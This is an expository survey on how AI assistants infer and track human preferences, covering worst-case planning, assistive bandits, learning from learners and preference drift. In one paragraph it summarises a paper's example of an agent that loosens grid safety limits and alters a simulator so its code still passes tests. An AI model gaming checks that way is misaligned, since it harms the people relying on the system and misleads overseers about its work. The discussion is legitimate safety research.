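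The worst-case planner never offers the trial because it assumes that trying climbing once instead of seeing a film will lose 9, however many evenings remain. Since Maya never climbs, the assistant never gets the evidence that could change its estimate, so it will refuse next year for the same reason. A rule meant to keep a robot off unknown terrain keeps Maya from new experiences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot that plans this way also avoids good things it has not met before, "like a giant pot of gold".

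Better odds may not help much either. Suppose 19 in 20 people like Maya come to love climbing. If the planner draws 50 reward functions from its posterior, there is still a 92 per cent chance that she hates climbing in at least one of them, and one is enough to make the planner refuse. The problem gets worse as the goal ages. With a sample of ten, the chance that at least one reward function ranks concerts above the cinema is 38 per cent on the day Maya writes the goal and 99 per cent five years later. By then the worst case is 0 for both, so the planner has no reason to prefer one to the other, even though Maya told it about both.

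The worst-case rule also depends on which option counts as zero, which in the table is the empty evening. If we measure everything against climbing instead, an empty evening is worth either −10 or +6. Its worst case is then −10, while climbing is worth 0, so the planner sends Maya climbing. In Lavaland, the best results came from using the average features of the training environment as the reference point, so that the robot fell back on what it would have done there. That is sensible near lava, but for Maya it means falling back on the kind of evening she was having when she wrote the goal.

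There is still good reason not to rely on expected value everywhere, because an expected-value planner acts on the average reward function, which is a single fixed objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts at random, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. The paper gives the example of a program that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. The program could reduce them by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, and then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

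Their proof relies on strong assumptions, including that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of others. The danger they describe also comes from the agent's competence. In their model, limiting what the agent can do makes even a poor proxy useful. An assistant that can only book films and climbing sessions can do little harm, so it can reasonably choose by expected value.

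Another option is to apply the worst-case rule only to losses that Maya could not recover from. For example, the assistant might refuse anything that could turn out worse than −20 and otherwise go by expected value. It would still avoid lava but would offer her the trial, since a bad evening would mean a loss of 6 and she could then go back to the cinema. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important. Maya cannot answer a question about climbing until she has tried it, so the assistant may learn most by offering her an evening at the wall.

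## What do choices reveal about a person who is still finding out what they like?

Suppose the assistant does book Maya an evening at the climbing wall. Her choices after that are some evidence of how much she likes climbing, but weaker evidence than they appear, because she is still finding out herself. For now, we assume that her liking for climbing is fixed and only her knowledge of it grows, which makes this a case of taste discovery. Researchers mostly study such cases with the multi-armed bandit, a model named after slot machines.

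### Bandits, and helping someone play one

A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms, each with its own average reward. The player doesn't know these averages and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. Maya has two arms to choose from each evening, the cinema and climbing. She enjoys the cinema half the time, and has gone often enough to know this. She would enjoy climbing 70 per cent of the time, but she doesn't know that yet. An evening she enjoys gives a reward of 1, and any other evening gives 0.

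The usual measure of how well someone plays is regret, which is the amount she loses on average by not pulling the best arm every time:

$$\bar R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, and the other term is the average reward of the arm she pulled in round *t*. Each evening at the cinema adds 0.2 to Maya's regret, so over a hundred such evenings she misses 20 pleasant ones on average. She may not feel regret, because she may never find out what she missed. A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero in the long run.

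Chan and colleagues define two problems for someone watching the player. In the inverse bandit, the observer sees which arms the player pulls but not the rewards, and has to infer each arm's reward rate. In the assistive bandit, the observer is a robot that can also act. Each round, the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward, but the robot never sees the reward. Maya's assistant is in much the same position, because it knows what she asked for and what it booked, but not whether she enjoyed it.

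### One bad evening

Suppose Maya tries climbing first and is a greedy learner, meaning that each evening she picks the activity with the better average so far. With probability 0.3, her first evening of climbing is bad. Climbing then has an average of 0 against the cinema's 0.5, so she goes back to the cinema. She never climbs again, because watching films doesn't change climbing's average.

Even if the first evening goes well, she may give up later after a run of bad luck. If she gives up as soon as her bad evenings at the wall outnumber the good ones, the chance that she eventually gives up is 0.3/0.7, or 43 per cent.

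An observer who assumes that Maya knows her tastes will wrongly conclude that she prefers the cinema. If the observer sees one evening of climbing followed by 19 at the cinema, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that the cinema is worth about 2.9 more to her than climbing, when climbing is actually worth 0.2 more. The error grows with more data, and after a hundred evenings the inferred gap is 4.6.

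If the observer knows that she is greedy, it can infer only that her first evening was bad. If it initially considered every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for climbing, it should now assign a one in four chance to her liking climbing better than the cinema. The films she saw later don't change that figure, because she would have gone to them anyway.

Chan and colleagues found the same overconfidence in simulations with four arms and five different learning rules. They measured how much probability an observer gave to the true payout rates after seeing just five choices. An observer with the right model of learning always gave the true rates more probability than one who assumed that the person knew the best arm and sometimes made mistakes. For three of the five rules, the second observer gave the true rates less probability than it had before seeing any choices.

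### Copying the most frequent choice

Now let the assistant act. Suppose first that Maya does know her tastes and asks for climbing on 80 per cent of evenings, picking the cinema by mistake on the rest. The assistant can simply book whatever she has asked for most often. It will sometimes get this wrong in the first few evenings, when the counts are close. But Chan and colleagues prove that if each request is independent of the others, the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the arrangement lasts:

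$$\sum_{i} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$$

The sum runs over the worse arms, *f*<sub>i</sub> is the share of requests that go to arm *i*, and *f*\* is the share that goes to the best one. For Maya the limit is 1, so with the assistant she loses at most one pleasant evening on average over her whole life, whereas her own slips would lose her one every 25 evenings. Any strategy that has to learn the rates from scratch has a regret that, on some bandits, grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

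The same rule can fail forever if Maya is greedy. After a bad first evening of climbing, she asks for the cinema, and by the third evening it is also her most frequent request. The assistant books it, so she learns nothing more about climbing and neither of them has a reason to change. Random slips cancel out over many evenings, but a learner's mistake can persist because it can keep her from getting the evidence that would correct it. Chan and colleagues prove that this failure happens with positive probability in a bandit like hers, where the person knows one arm's rate but not the other's.

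### Exploring on her behalf

The assistant can break the deadlock by occasionally booking climbing, whatever Maya asks for. Chan and colleagues also prove that this works for anyone who most often asks for the arm with the best record so far. Their robot pulls every arm at scheduled times that become increasingly rare, and otherwise pulls the arm that the person has requested most. The scheduled pulls never stop, so the person's record for each arm approaches its true rate, but they become rare enough that the average reward lost to them per round falls to zero.

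The proof does not guarantee that the assistant learns quickly. Suppose the assistant books climbing on evenings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the first climbing evening is bad. The chance that Maya's good climbing evenings outnumber her bad ones is 73 per cent by evening 100 and 98 per cent by evening 1,000, nearly three years in. Even then, the assistant waits until her requests for climbing outnumber all her earlier requests for the cinema. A practical assistant would run most of its trials near the start.

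In one version of the task, a simulated robot decided each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. It learned to start by pulling all the arms about equally, which gave the person some experience of each. It then let her choose and watched what she picked, and for the remaining rounds it pulled the arm she seemed to favour. Robots trained to help someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

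Most real assistants can suggest plans for an evening but can't book them against someone's wishes. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a recommender system that can only make suggestions. For each option, the user has a range of plausible values that narrows as she tries it. She rejects a suggestion only if some other option's whole range lies above the suggested option's range. The system observes only whether she accepts.

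In this model an acceptance means little, because an inexperienced user accepts nearly everything. A rejection is more informative, but it may rest on a few unlucky evenings, so the system has to let Maya build up experience before it rules anything out. With two options and a standard setting for how cautious the user is, the method of Yao and colleagues first collects 80 acceptances to be 95 per cent sure of finding her favourite, and 400 to be 99 per cent sure. They prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth in the data needed. A system that saw how much she enjoyed each evening would need only about 50 per cent more data to go from 95 to 99 per cent. It therefore seems worth asking Maya how her evening went, although Yao and colleagues point out that few users answer such questions.

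### Why a poor learner can be easier to help

How much the assistant can help Maya also depends on how she learns. Suppose she repeats an activity after a good evening and switches after a bad one, a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. This is a poor way to find out what she likes, because she never settles on one activity. In the long run, she spends 37.5 per cent of her evenings at the cinema.

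But the assistant can now learn everything it needs from her requests. If it booked climbing yesterday, she asks for climbing again if she enjoyed it and for the cinema if she didn't. The assistant can therefore keep a perfect record of her good and bad evenings and apply the best available bandit strategy to it. Chan and colleagues prove that, when each reward is either 0 or 1, the pair can match the lowest regret any single player could achieve.

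To do so, the assistant has to overrule her. After a bad evening at the wall, Maya asks for the cinema, but the assistant has counted seven good evenings in ten at the wall and books it again. If the assistant had to give Maya whatever she chose in order to observe her choices, she would lose good evenings by constantly switching, and the rule would lose much of its appeal.

This example reflects a general limit. For the robot to pick the wrong arm with probability at most *f*, the person's requests must carry at least (1 − *f*) log<sub>2</sub> *N* − 1 bits of information about which of the *N* arms is best. With four arms and one error in ten, that is 0.8 bits. The simulations were consistent with this limit. Across a dozen learning rules, those whose first five requests carried more information about the best arm tended to lead to lower regret when a robot helped, with a correlation of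 −0.82.

### What a wrong model of the learner costs

In their main simulations, Chan and colleagues gave a simulated person 50 rounds with four arms, each with a random payout rate between 0 and 1. Always choosing the best arm would have paid out about 40 times on average. They trained a separate neural network to assist each of several kinds of simulated person, then paired every network with every kind. The table shows how much each pairing changed the total reward compared with having no robot.

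| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she knows the best arm | Robot has the worst of the other learning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with one choice in ten at random | +2.13 | −3.95 | −2.20 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 | −1.19 |
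| Gittins index (close to the best possible play) | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

With the right model, the robot helped every player who could improve. Win-stay, lose-shift ended with a regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted player. The Gittins player did slightly worse with the robot because the training was approximate.

Assuming that the person already knew her tastes left four of the five learners worse off than no help. The mostly greedy learner lost almost a tenth of the reward the best arm would have given. The results in the last column are nearly as bad, so a designer needs to know roughly how people learn, not just that they do. However, the robot trained on the mostly greedy rule helped all four of the imperfect learners, by between 0.33 and 2.13. That rule might be a reasonable default, but all of these learners were short programs, and Chan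 and colleagues say that they do not have access to the rule people really use.

People also have biases that none of these rules include. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a person who gives too much weight to losses and unlikely outcomes. Their robot knew the exact form of the bias and could see what kind of outcome each pull produced. When the riskier arm was better, the robot raised the average return over 300 rounds from 82.0 to 84.1, a gain that was not statistically significant. An unbiased player earned 100.4. When the safer arm was better, removing the bias lowered the return slightly.

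### What the moment of giving up reveals

When Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find someone's reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later methods relied on the assumption that the person being observed was already an expert.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues studied the same question with artificial agents in *Learning from a Learner* (2019). They assumed that an agent's behaviour improves over time and inferred its reward from the improvements. Their observer could then outperform the agent it had watched. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of snapshots of the parameters that control the agent's behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer sees only the agent's states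 and actions, but is assumed to know how fast the agent learns. Someone observing Maya could not look up such parameters or how fast she learns.

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied what an observer can learn from the timing of someone's choices in a bandit problem. Someone who already knows her favourite option picks it every time, so her choices don't show how much worse the others are. A careful learner tries every option and drops each one once its results are clearly worse than the best option's. She can tell sooner when the gap is large, so the time at which she drops an option indicates how much worse it is.

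Maya's uncertainty about an option shrinks with the square root of the number of times she has tried it. So if she gives up pottery after 5 evenings and a choir after 20, pottery falls short of her favourite by about twice as much as the choir does. For two standard bandit algorithms, Guo and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the algorithm can estimate the rewards from the choices alone, almost as accurately as if it had seen them. They also prove that after *n* tries of an option, no method can guarantee an error much smaller than 1/√*n*, so one evening at the wall tells an observer very little. The more a person explores, and the more regret she builds up in doing so, the better an observer can tell how much she likes each thing.

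The result also depends on the rule the person uses to choose. Suppose Maya decides in advance to pick activities at random for a month and then stick with the one she enjoyed most. With a long enough trial, this strategy nearly always finds her favourite. But the length of the trial doesn't depend on what she experiences, so her choices show which activity she enjoyed most but not by how much.

### If we know only that she learns

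Since nobody knows Maya's rule, it would help to assume less about it. A common minimal assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per evening shrinks towards zero, whatever rule she follows. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used this assumption to estimate how much a click was worth to advertisers on Microsoft's search engine. For each possible value of a click, they worked out how much regret the advertiser's bids would imply, and kept the values for which that regret was small.

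They could not check their estimates, because only the advertisers knew the true values. Nisan and Noti (2016) could check theirs in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, because their data came from an experiment that had assigned the values. 120 people, in groups of five, bid for simulated advertising slots in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Half of them knew what a click was worth to them, and the rest had to work it out from their earnings, much as Maya has to find out what climbing is worth to her.

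Participants' regret fell as they gained experience, and the estimates were off by 23 to 26 per cent overall. The estimates were slightly less accurate for people who had to deduce their value, but the difference was not significant. The method failed mainly for people who had drawn low values. They kept overbidding, perhaps out of frustration at losing, and those with the lowest value still missed out on more than half of what they could have earned. In one type of auction, the estimates for them were off by about 40 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for those with the highest value. So even this mild assumption fits some people badly, and because the values were assigned by chance, the poor fit comes from their situation.

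Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what an observer can infer in general from such a learner. Their observer sees her choices and makes a fresh guess at her reward function every round. One way to score the guesses is to ask how much she would lose if someone acted on them, which they call the best-response distance. If her own regret after *T* rounds is at most *f*(*T*), the observer can keep its total loss to

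$$D_{BR} \le 1 + f(T)$$

The assistant guesses that whatever Maya chose last time is best. Its first guess has no earlier choice to go on, but the regret is at most 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each later guess has the same regret as her previous choice. If Maya's regret over a hundred evenings is 5, the assistant's is therefore at most 6. When the best choice depends on the situation, the assistant copies what she last did in the same situation, and its total regret exceeds hers by at most the number of situations.

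The guarantee is only that the assistant will do about as well as the person it copies, which doesn't help the Maya who gave up climbing after one bad evening. Her regret grows by 0.2 every evening, so she is not a no-regret learner, and an assistant that copies her will always book the cinema.

It also covers only the best action. If the cinema closes, the assistant needs to know what Maya's other options are worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of estimating those values works for every no-regret learner. Suppose Maya goes to the cinema every evening. She has no regret whether the cinema is worth 1 to her and climbing 0, or both are worth 0.5. Her choices are the same in both cases, so any guess the assistant makes is wrong in at least one of them, and more evenings will not help. If we measure each evening's error as the straight-line distance between the guessed and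 true values, the errors over a hundred evenings add up to at least 35 in one of the cases.

Ng and Russell found the same ambiguity in the choices of experts. The more hopeful result of Guo and colleagues is consistent with this, because their learners have to try every option. A no-regret learner may find her favourite at once and never try anything else.

### Learning from someone who keeps making mistakes

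The assistant can learn much more if Maya never quite stops choosing the worse option. In the second model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, she has an estimate of how good each activity is and follows the Boltzmann model using that estimate, which approaches the truth as she gains experience. The observer looks for the reward function that would produce the choice rates it has seen so far:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\right) + c$$

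Here *p*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) is the share of past choices that went to action *a*, and |*A*| is the number of actions. Choices reveal only the differences between rewards, so the constant *c* fixes their total.

Suppose β = 5 and each activity's value is its average, 0.7 for climbing and 0.5 for the cinema. Once Maya knows these values, she climbs on 73 per cent of evenings, and the assistant correctly infers a gap of 0.2 from that rate. Now suppose that she thinks the two are equally good for the first 20 evenings. If her choices match their expected rates, the assistant infers a gap of 0.155 after 100 evenings and 0.195 after 1,000. The assistant doesn't need to work out when she was still learning, because her later choices far outnumber the early ones.

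Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. The observer's total error combines its error about what the person currently believes with the person's error about her own tastes. If the person's total error over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T*, the observer's grows only slightly faster than √*T*, so its average error per round shrinks towards zero. A similar result holds when there are several situations.

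The guarantee has conditions that Maya may not meet. It applies only after she has tried every activity at least once, and it is weak if she rarely chooses one of them. The observer also has to know β. The model assumes that an activity gives the same reward every time, but Maya enjoys some evenings at the wall more than others, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to rewards that vary by chance. The guarantee again excludes the greedy Maya, because her estimate of climbing stays at 0.

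They also state two conjectures about this kind of learner. Both use a stricter standard than finding the best action. It compares the choice rates implied by the guessed and true reward functions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Conjecture 1 is that, in a single situation, some method keeps the total divergence within a fixed multiple of β√(|*A*|*T*). Conjecture 2 extends this to several situations, with a bound of β√*T* times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions. As of early December 2026, we know of no paper that settles either conjecture.

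Both conjectures seem too broad as worded, based on a short argument of our own. The model allows people who learn very slowly, including someone whose total error about her own tastes grows like *T*<sup>0.9</sup>. She could then make the same choices in every round under two true reward functions that differ by about *T*<sup>−0.1</sup>. The divergence depends on the square of that difference, so any guess is off by around *T*<sup>−0.2</sup> per round for at least one of the two. This adds up to *T*<sup>0.8</sup>, which eventually exceeds any multiple of √*T*. The conjectures may still be true for people who learn faster.

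### A liking that never changes

All the methods so far look for one true reward function that stays the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person's preference differ from one round to the next. In the long run, its algorithms achieve at least 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies for the person and the assistant would have. But the person knows her current preference at the start of every round, so she has nothing to discover. The sequence of preferences is also fixed in advance, so nothing she tries can change it.

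None of these models covers someone who is finding out what she likes while her tastes are also changing. If climbing bored Maya for her first ten evenings at the wall and practice then made her like it, climbing has no single value for the assistant to recover. The averaging method would estimate a value between her old taste and her new one, and the more evenings it had recorded before the change, the longer its estimate would take to approach her new taste.

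## How can a system keep up with preferences that drift?

If an assistant gave Maya's recent choices more weight, it would notice sooner that she has come to like climbing, but it would also react to a few unusual evenings. Researchers use "preference drift" for any change in the preferences they are trying to estimate, whatever its cause. For now we assume that a system should follow every change, though whether it should is a separate question.

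### Three models of a moving reward

When preferences drift, each round *t* in the Boltzmann model has its own reward function, so the values *Q*<sub>t</sub> replace *Q*. Without further assumptions, the problem is impossible. If Maya's reward function on Tuesday could be completely unrelated to Monday's, the assistant would have to estimate each one from a single choice. Every method therefore assumes something about how the reward function changes.

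| Model | How the reward function moves | Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | A little in each round | Practice slowly gives her a liking for climbing |
| Sudden switches | Not at all, except at a few unknown times | One week she is simply tired of films |
| Event-driven change | Not at all, until something happens in her life | She has a child and comes to prefer quiet evenings |

Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, describe a person's preferences as a list of weights *w* that add up to 1. They measure drift by the total distance the weights travel:

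$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

If Maya moves all her weight from the cinema to climbing, two weights change by 1 each, so *V* is 2, whether she does this overnight or in small steps over a year. If she then moves it all back to the cinema, *V* rises to 4. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) count the number of switches instead of adding up the changes in weight, and assume that preferences stay fixed between switches. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues tie each change to a life event, which can alter several related preferences at once.

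These models treat old choices differently. Under gradual drift, a choice becomes steadily less informative with age. Under sudden switches, every choice since the last switch is equally informative and earlier ones may be useless, so the main task is to find the switch. If the assistant knows that an event may have changed someone's preferences, it can become less confident before it sees a new choice. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident that Maya prefers the cinema to climbing, and she values whichever activity she prefers 3 units more than the other, with β = 1. One evening of climbing lowers its confidence to 49 per cent. Now suppose that she has just been through a kind of event that reverses this preference 15 per cent of the time. The assistant should lower its confidence to about 82 per cent before she chooses anything, and the same evening of climbing then lowers it to 18 per cent.

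### How quickly to forget

Suppose Maya goes to the cinema on 20 evenings and then climbs on the next 10. The plain average gives climbing a share of 10/30, or 0.33, so the assistant still expects her to choose a film. An exponentially weighted estimate *m* keeps a fixed fraction λ of its old value at each step and takes the rest from the latest choice *x*, which is 1 for climbing and 0 for the cinema:

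$$m_t = \lambda\, m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, x_t$$

With λ = 0.9, the estimate is 0 after the 20 films and 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.65, after the 10 evenings of climbing. It passes one half on the seventh evening of climbing, while the plain average would not pass it until the 21st.

However, the weighted estimate reacts more to noise. Suppose Maya's tastes are steady and she climbs on one evening in five. If she climbs three evenings in a row by chance, the weighted estimate jumps from 0.2 to 0.42, while a plain average that already covers 100 evenings rises only to 0.22. The table compares several rules. Its last column gives the standard deviation of each estimate for someone with steady tastes who picks each activity half the time.

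| Rule | Estimate after the 10 climbing evenings | Typical error with steady tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all 30 choices | 0.33 | 0.09, and falling as choices accumulate |
| Keep 99% of the old value | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Keep 90% | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Keep 70% | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Average the last 10 choices only | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The last rule, called a sliding window, does so well here only because Maya changed exactly ten evenings ago. With a window of 20, the estimate would be 0.5.

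Forgetting works the same way when the assistant fits a reward function. Instead of multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, which ignores their order, a program can add up the logarithms and shrink each term according to its age:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda^{T-t} \log P(a_t \mid r)$$

For Maya's 30 evenings and β = 1, the undiscounted model infers that the cinema is worth 0.69 more to her than climbing. With λ = 0.9 it infers that climbing is worth 0.75 more.

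### From film ratings to language models

Designers of recommender systems faced this problem early because their systems collect ratings over years. Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative filtering with temporal dynamics* (2009) modelled how film ratings change over time. Koren objected to dropping old ratings or giving them less weight because both lose too much useful information, so he modelled lasting tastes and passing effects separately.

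Work on bandits mostly kept using the simpler tools, sliding windows and discounting. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) traces sliding windows in bandits to Garivier and Moulines in 2011, and discounting in a common family of bandits to Russac and colleagues in 2019.

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) models the changing preferences of mice exploring a maze. The reward function is a weighted sum of a few maps of where the animal wants to be. Only the weights drift, so the method tracks far fewer numbers than it would if each location's reward could change independently.

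Developers often train language models directly on pairwise comparisons of answers, without first fitting a separate reward function. This method is called direct preference optimisation. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to preferences that drift. The paper's version lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry model change over time and gives older comparisons exponentially less weight. If each period keeps 95 per cent of the weight, a comparison from 20 periods ago counts 36 per cent as much as a new one. The experiments used simulated drift.

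### Correcting a written memory

PAHF, a system built by Liang and colleagues, keeps short notes about each user in ordinary language. When a request is ambiguous and the notes do not help, it asks a question before acting. If the user objects afterwards, it revises the notes. For example, Kate tells a household robot that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and when the robot brings Coke she says that she prefers tea when sleepy, so the robot adds an exception to its first note. On the third day it brings tea, but she has since switched to coffee, so the note is out of date and the robot has to change it again.

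Questions and corrections deal with different errors. A robot asks when it knows that it lacks information. After a switch it has a confident note that happens to be wrong, so it sees no reason to ask. Liang and colleagues prove that without corrections the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rounds *T*, even if preferences switch only once. With both kinds of feedback it is at most of the order of

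$$K + \gamma\, T\, m^{-k}$$

Here *K* is the number of switches, γ is the share of requests that are ambiguous, and the robot asks up to *k* questions with *m* equally informative answers each. Over 300 evenings with three switches and 60 ambiguous requests, if the robot asks two four-answer questions about each ambiguous request, this comes to about seven mistakes, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that one correction after a switch corrects all the resulting errors.

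The experiments covered household tasks for 40 users and online shopping for 20, with language models playing the users. To simulate drift, Liang and colleagues replaced each user's description with a new one. The agents then had time to learn the new preferences before being tested without feedback. The table gives the share of test tasks they completed correctly.

| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
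|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, questions only | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, an agent that only asked questions did worse after the switch than one with no memory, because it kept acting on its old notes. Corrections account for most of the recovery, and adding questions made little difference to the household result. Even the full system failed about three tasks in ten. The simulated users also corrected mistakes reliably, whereas a real person in Maya's position might put up with a dull film and say nothing.

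### Following a gradual shift

PREFER adjusts numbers after each rating instead of rewriting notes. It summarises product reviews for shoppers and has to learn which aspects of a product each shopper cares about, such as scent or packaging. The shopper rates every summary between 0 and 1. The program subtracts a running average of her past ratings to get a centred rating $\tilde f$, and updates the weight on each aspect *k*:

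$$w_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_k \exp(\eta\, \tilde f\, z_k)}{\sum_j w_j \exp(\eta\, \tilde f\, z_j)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the share of the summary devoted to aspect *k*, and η sets how fast the program learns. Maya's assistant could use the same rule for activities. Suppose it gives the cinema a weight of 0.8 and climbing a weight of 0.2, and she rates an evening of climbing 0.3 above her usual score. With η = 1, the weight on climbing rises to 0.25.

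Because the rule multiplies the weights, a very small weight takes a long time to recover. If every climbing evening scored 0.3 above her usual rating, a weight of 0.01 would take 16 evenings to pass one half, and a weight of 0.0001 would take 31. PREFER sets a fixed minimum for each weight, which limits this delay.

Like the assistant that booked climbing unasked, the program also has to keep trying things it doesn't predict people will like. Roy and colleagues compared a version that always picks the best-scoring review sentences with one that picks partly at random. They simulated a shopper whose interest shifted from one aspect to another at a steady rate over a set period. Both versions lagged behind the shift, but the partly random one gradually moved its weight to the new interest, while the version that always picked the best-scoring sentences recovered only weakly.

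They also prove a bound on a stand-in for the program's loss. With a suitably small minimum weight, the average loss per round shrinks roughly like (1 + *V*<sub>T</sub>)/√*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound still shrinks if Maya's tastes change once and then settle. If they keep moving at a steady pace, *V*<sub>T</sub> grows in proportion to *T* and the bound no longer shrinks. Roy and colleagues also point out that the bound doesn't show how close the estimated weights are to the true ones. In addition, η shrinks over time. At one plausible setting it falls to a tenth of its starting value after about 100 rounds, so the program reacts less to a late change than to an early one.

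One of the studies had 61 human participants, who preferred a summary written for a given scenario to a generic one in 69.9 per cent of comparisons. Nobody's preferences had to change, so this result is not evidence about drift.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A discount or a window weakens all the old evidence, including evidence about tastes that have not changed. If Maya takes up climbing but still hates late nights, her assistant should forget what it learned about films and keep what it learned about bedtimes. PEARL tries to forget selectively in this way when choosing which of several language-model answers to show a user.

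The program describes each possible answer for a user by a list *g* of 128 numbers from a small neural network. It also keeps a matrix *A* that records how much evidence it has about each kind of feature, and computes its uncertainty about an answer as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{g^{\top} A^{-1} g}$$

Ordinarily σ can only fall, since every new observation adds to *A*. PEARL lets it rise again. It tracks how large its prediction errors for each user usually are. When an error exceeds that level, it adds a term to the inverse matrix:

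$$A^{-1} \;\leftarrow\; A^{-1} + \eta\,(r - \hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

Here *r* is the user's rating and $\hat r$ is the predicted rating. The term raises uncertainty most for answers that resemble the one that caused the surprise, and a cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its level before the program had any data. The program then experiments more with those answers. For users whose ratings it predicts well, it mostly picks the answer with the highest predicted rating.

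Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that if only *s* of *d* directions have changed, and the program was about equally sure of all of them, uniform discounting adds *d*/*s* times as much uncertainty as it needs to. If 5 of 128 directions have changed, it adds about 26 times as much as it needs to.

PEARL was tested on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. The ratings were real, but the drift was simulated by reversing some users' ratings, so that the answer a user had liked best became the one she liked least. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

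| Method | No one's ratings inverted | Half of users inverted | Three quarters inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Keeps learning, but never experiments | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Stops learning before the change | 0.664 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Picks at random | 0.554 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

Continuing to learn helped by far the most. A program that stopped learning did worse than chance when the preferences of three quarters of users had changed. PEARL added about 0.04 to the result of simple continued learning.

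That extra gain may not carry over to practice, because a real user has each interaction only once. On the first pass through the data, PEARL was slightly behind when a quarter of the users had changed, had no significant lead when half had, and was ahead only when three quarters had. Inverting all of a user's ratings is also an odd test of selective forgetting, because it leaves none of their earlier preferences intact.

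Sliding windows did badly in this comparison, reaching 0.560 at best when half the users' preferences were inverted. But the windows held at most 1,000 interactions and seem to have been shared across all users, so they would have averaged less than one interaction per user. A window that kept each user's last ten choices might have done better.

### When a life event implies a new preference

All three methods learn from reactions to what they did. But in conversation, people often mention that their lives have changed without saying what they now want. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test whether language models can infer the new preference.

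One of their simulated users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she asks an assistant for comfort after a break-up and says that she likes its stories and imagery. Over the next two months she goes through a restaurant fire and wins a heritage award, among other events, and comes to prefer step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence. The test gives the model five possible replies. The right one gives her three steps to follow, and one of the wrong ones tells her a story, the kind of reply she used to like.

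HorizonBench has 4,245 such questions about 360 users. Each user has six months of conversation, averaging about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The preference has changed in 59 per cent of the questions.

The histories are synthetic because real conversations do not record when a preference changed or what caused it. Three language models wrote them from a list of each user's preferences that links related ones. A life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing preferences, a rate that Li and colleagues based on their survey of real people. When it does, a language model writes the event and new values for two to five linked preferences. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new values. Later conversations may reveal them, so some questions come with more evidence than the event alone.

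Li and colleagues then gave 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the earlier conversations, and kept a question only if all five got it wrong. The remaining questions have right answers that look unattractive to someone who does not know the user, so a model can score below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. Ten of the 25 models they tested did so, even with the full history.

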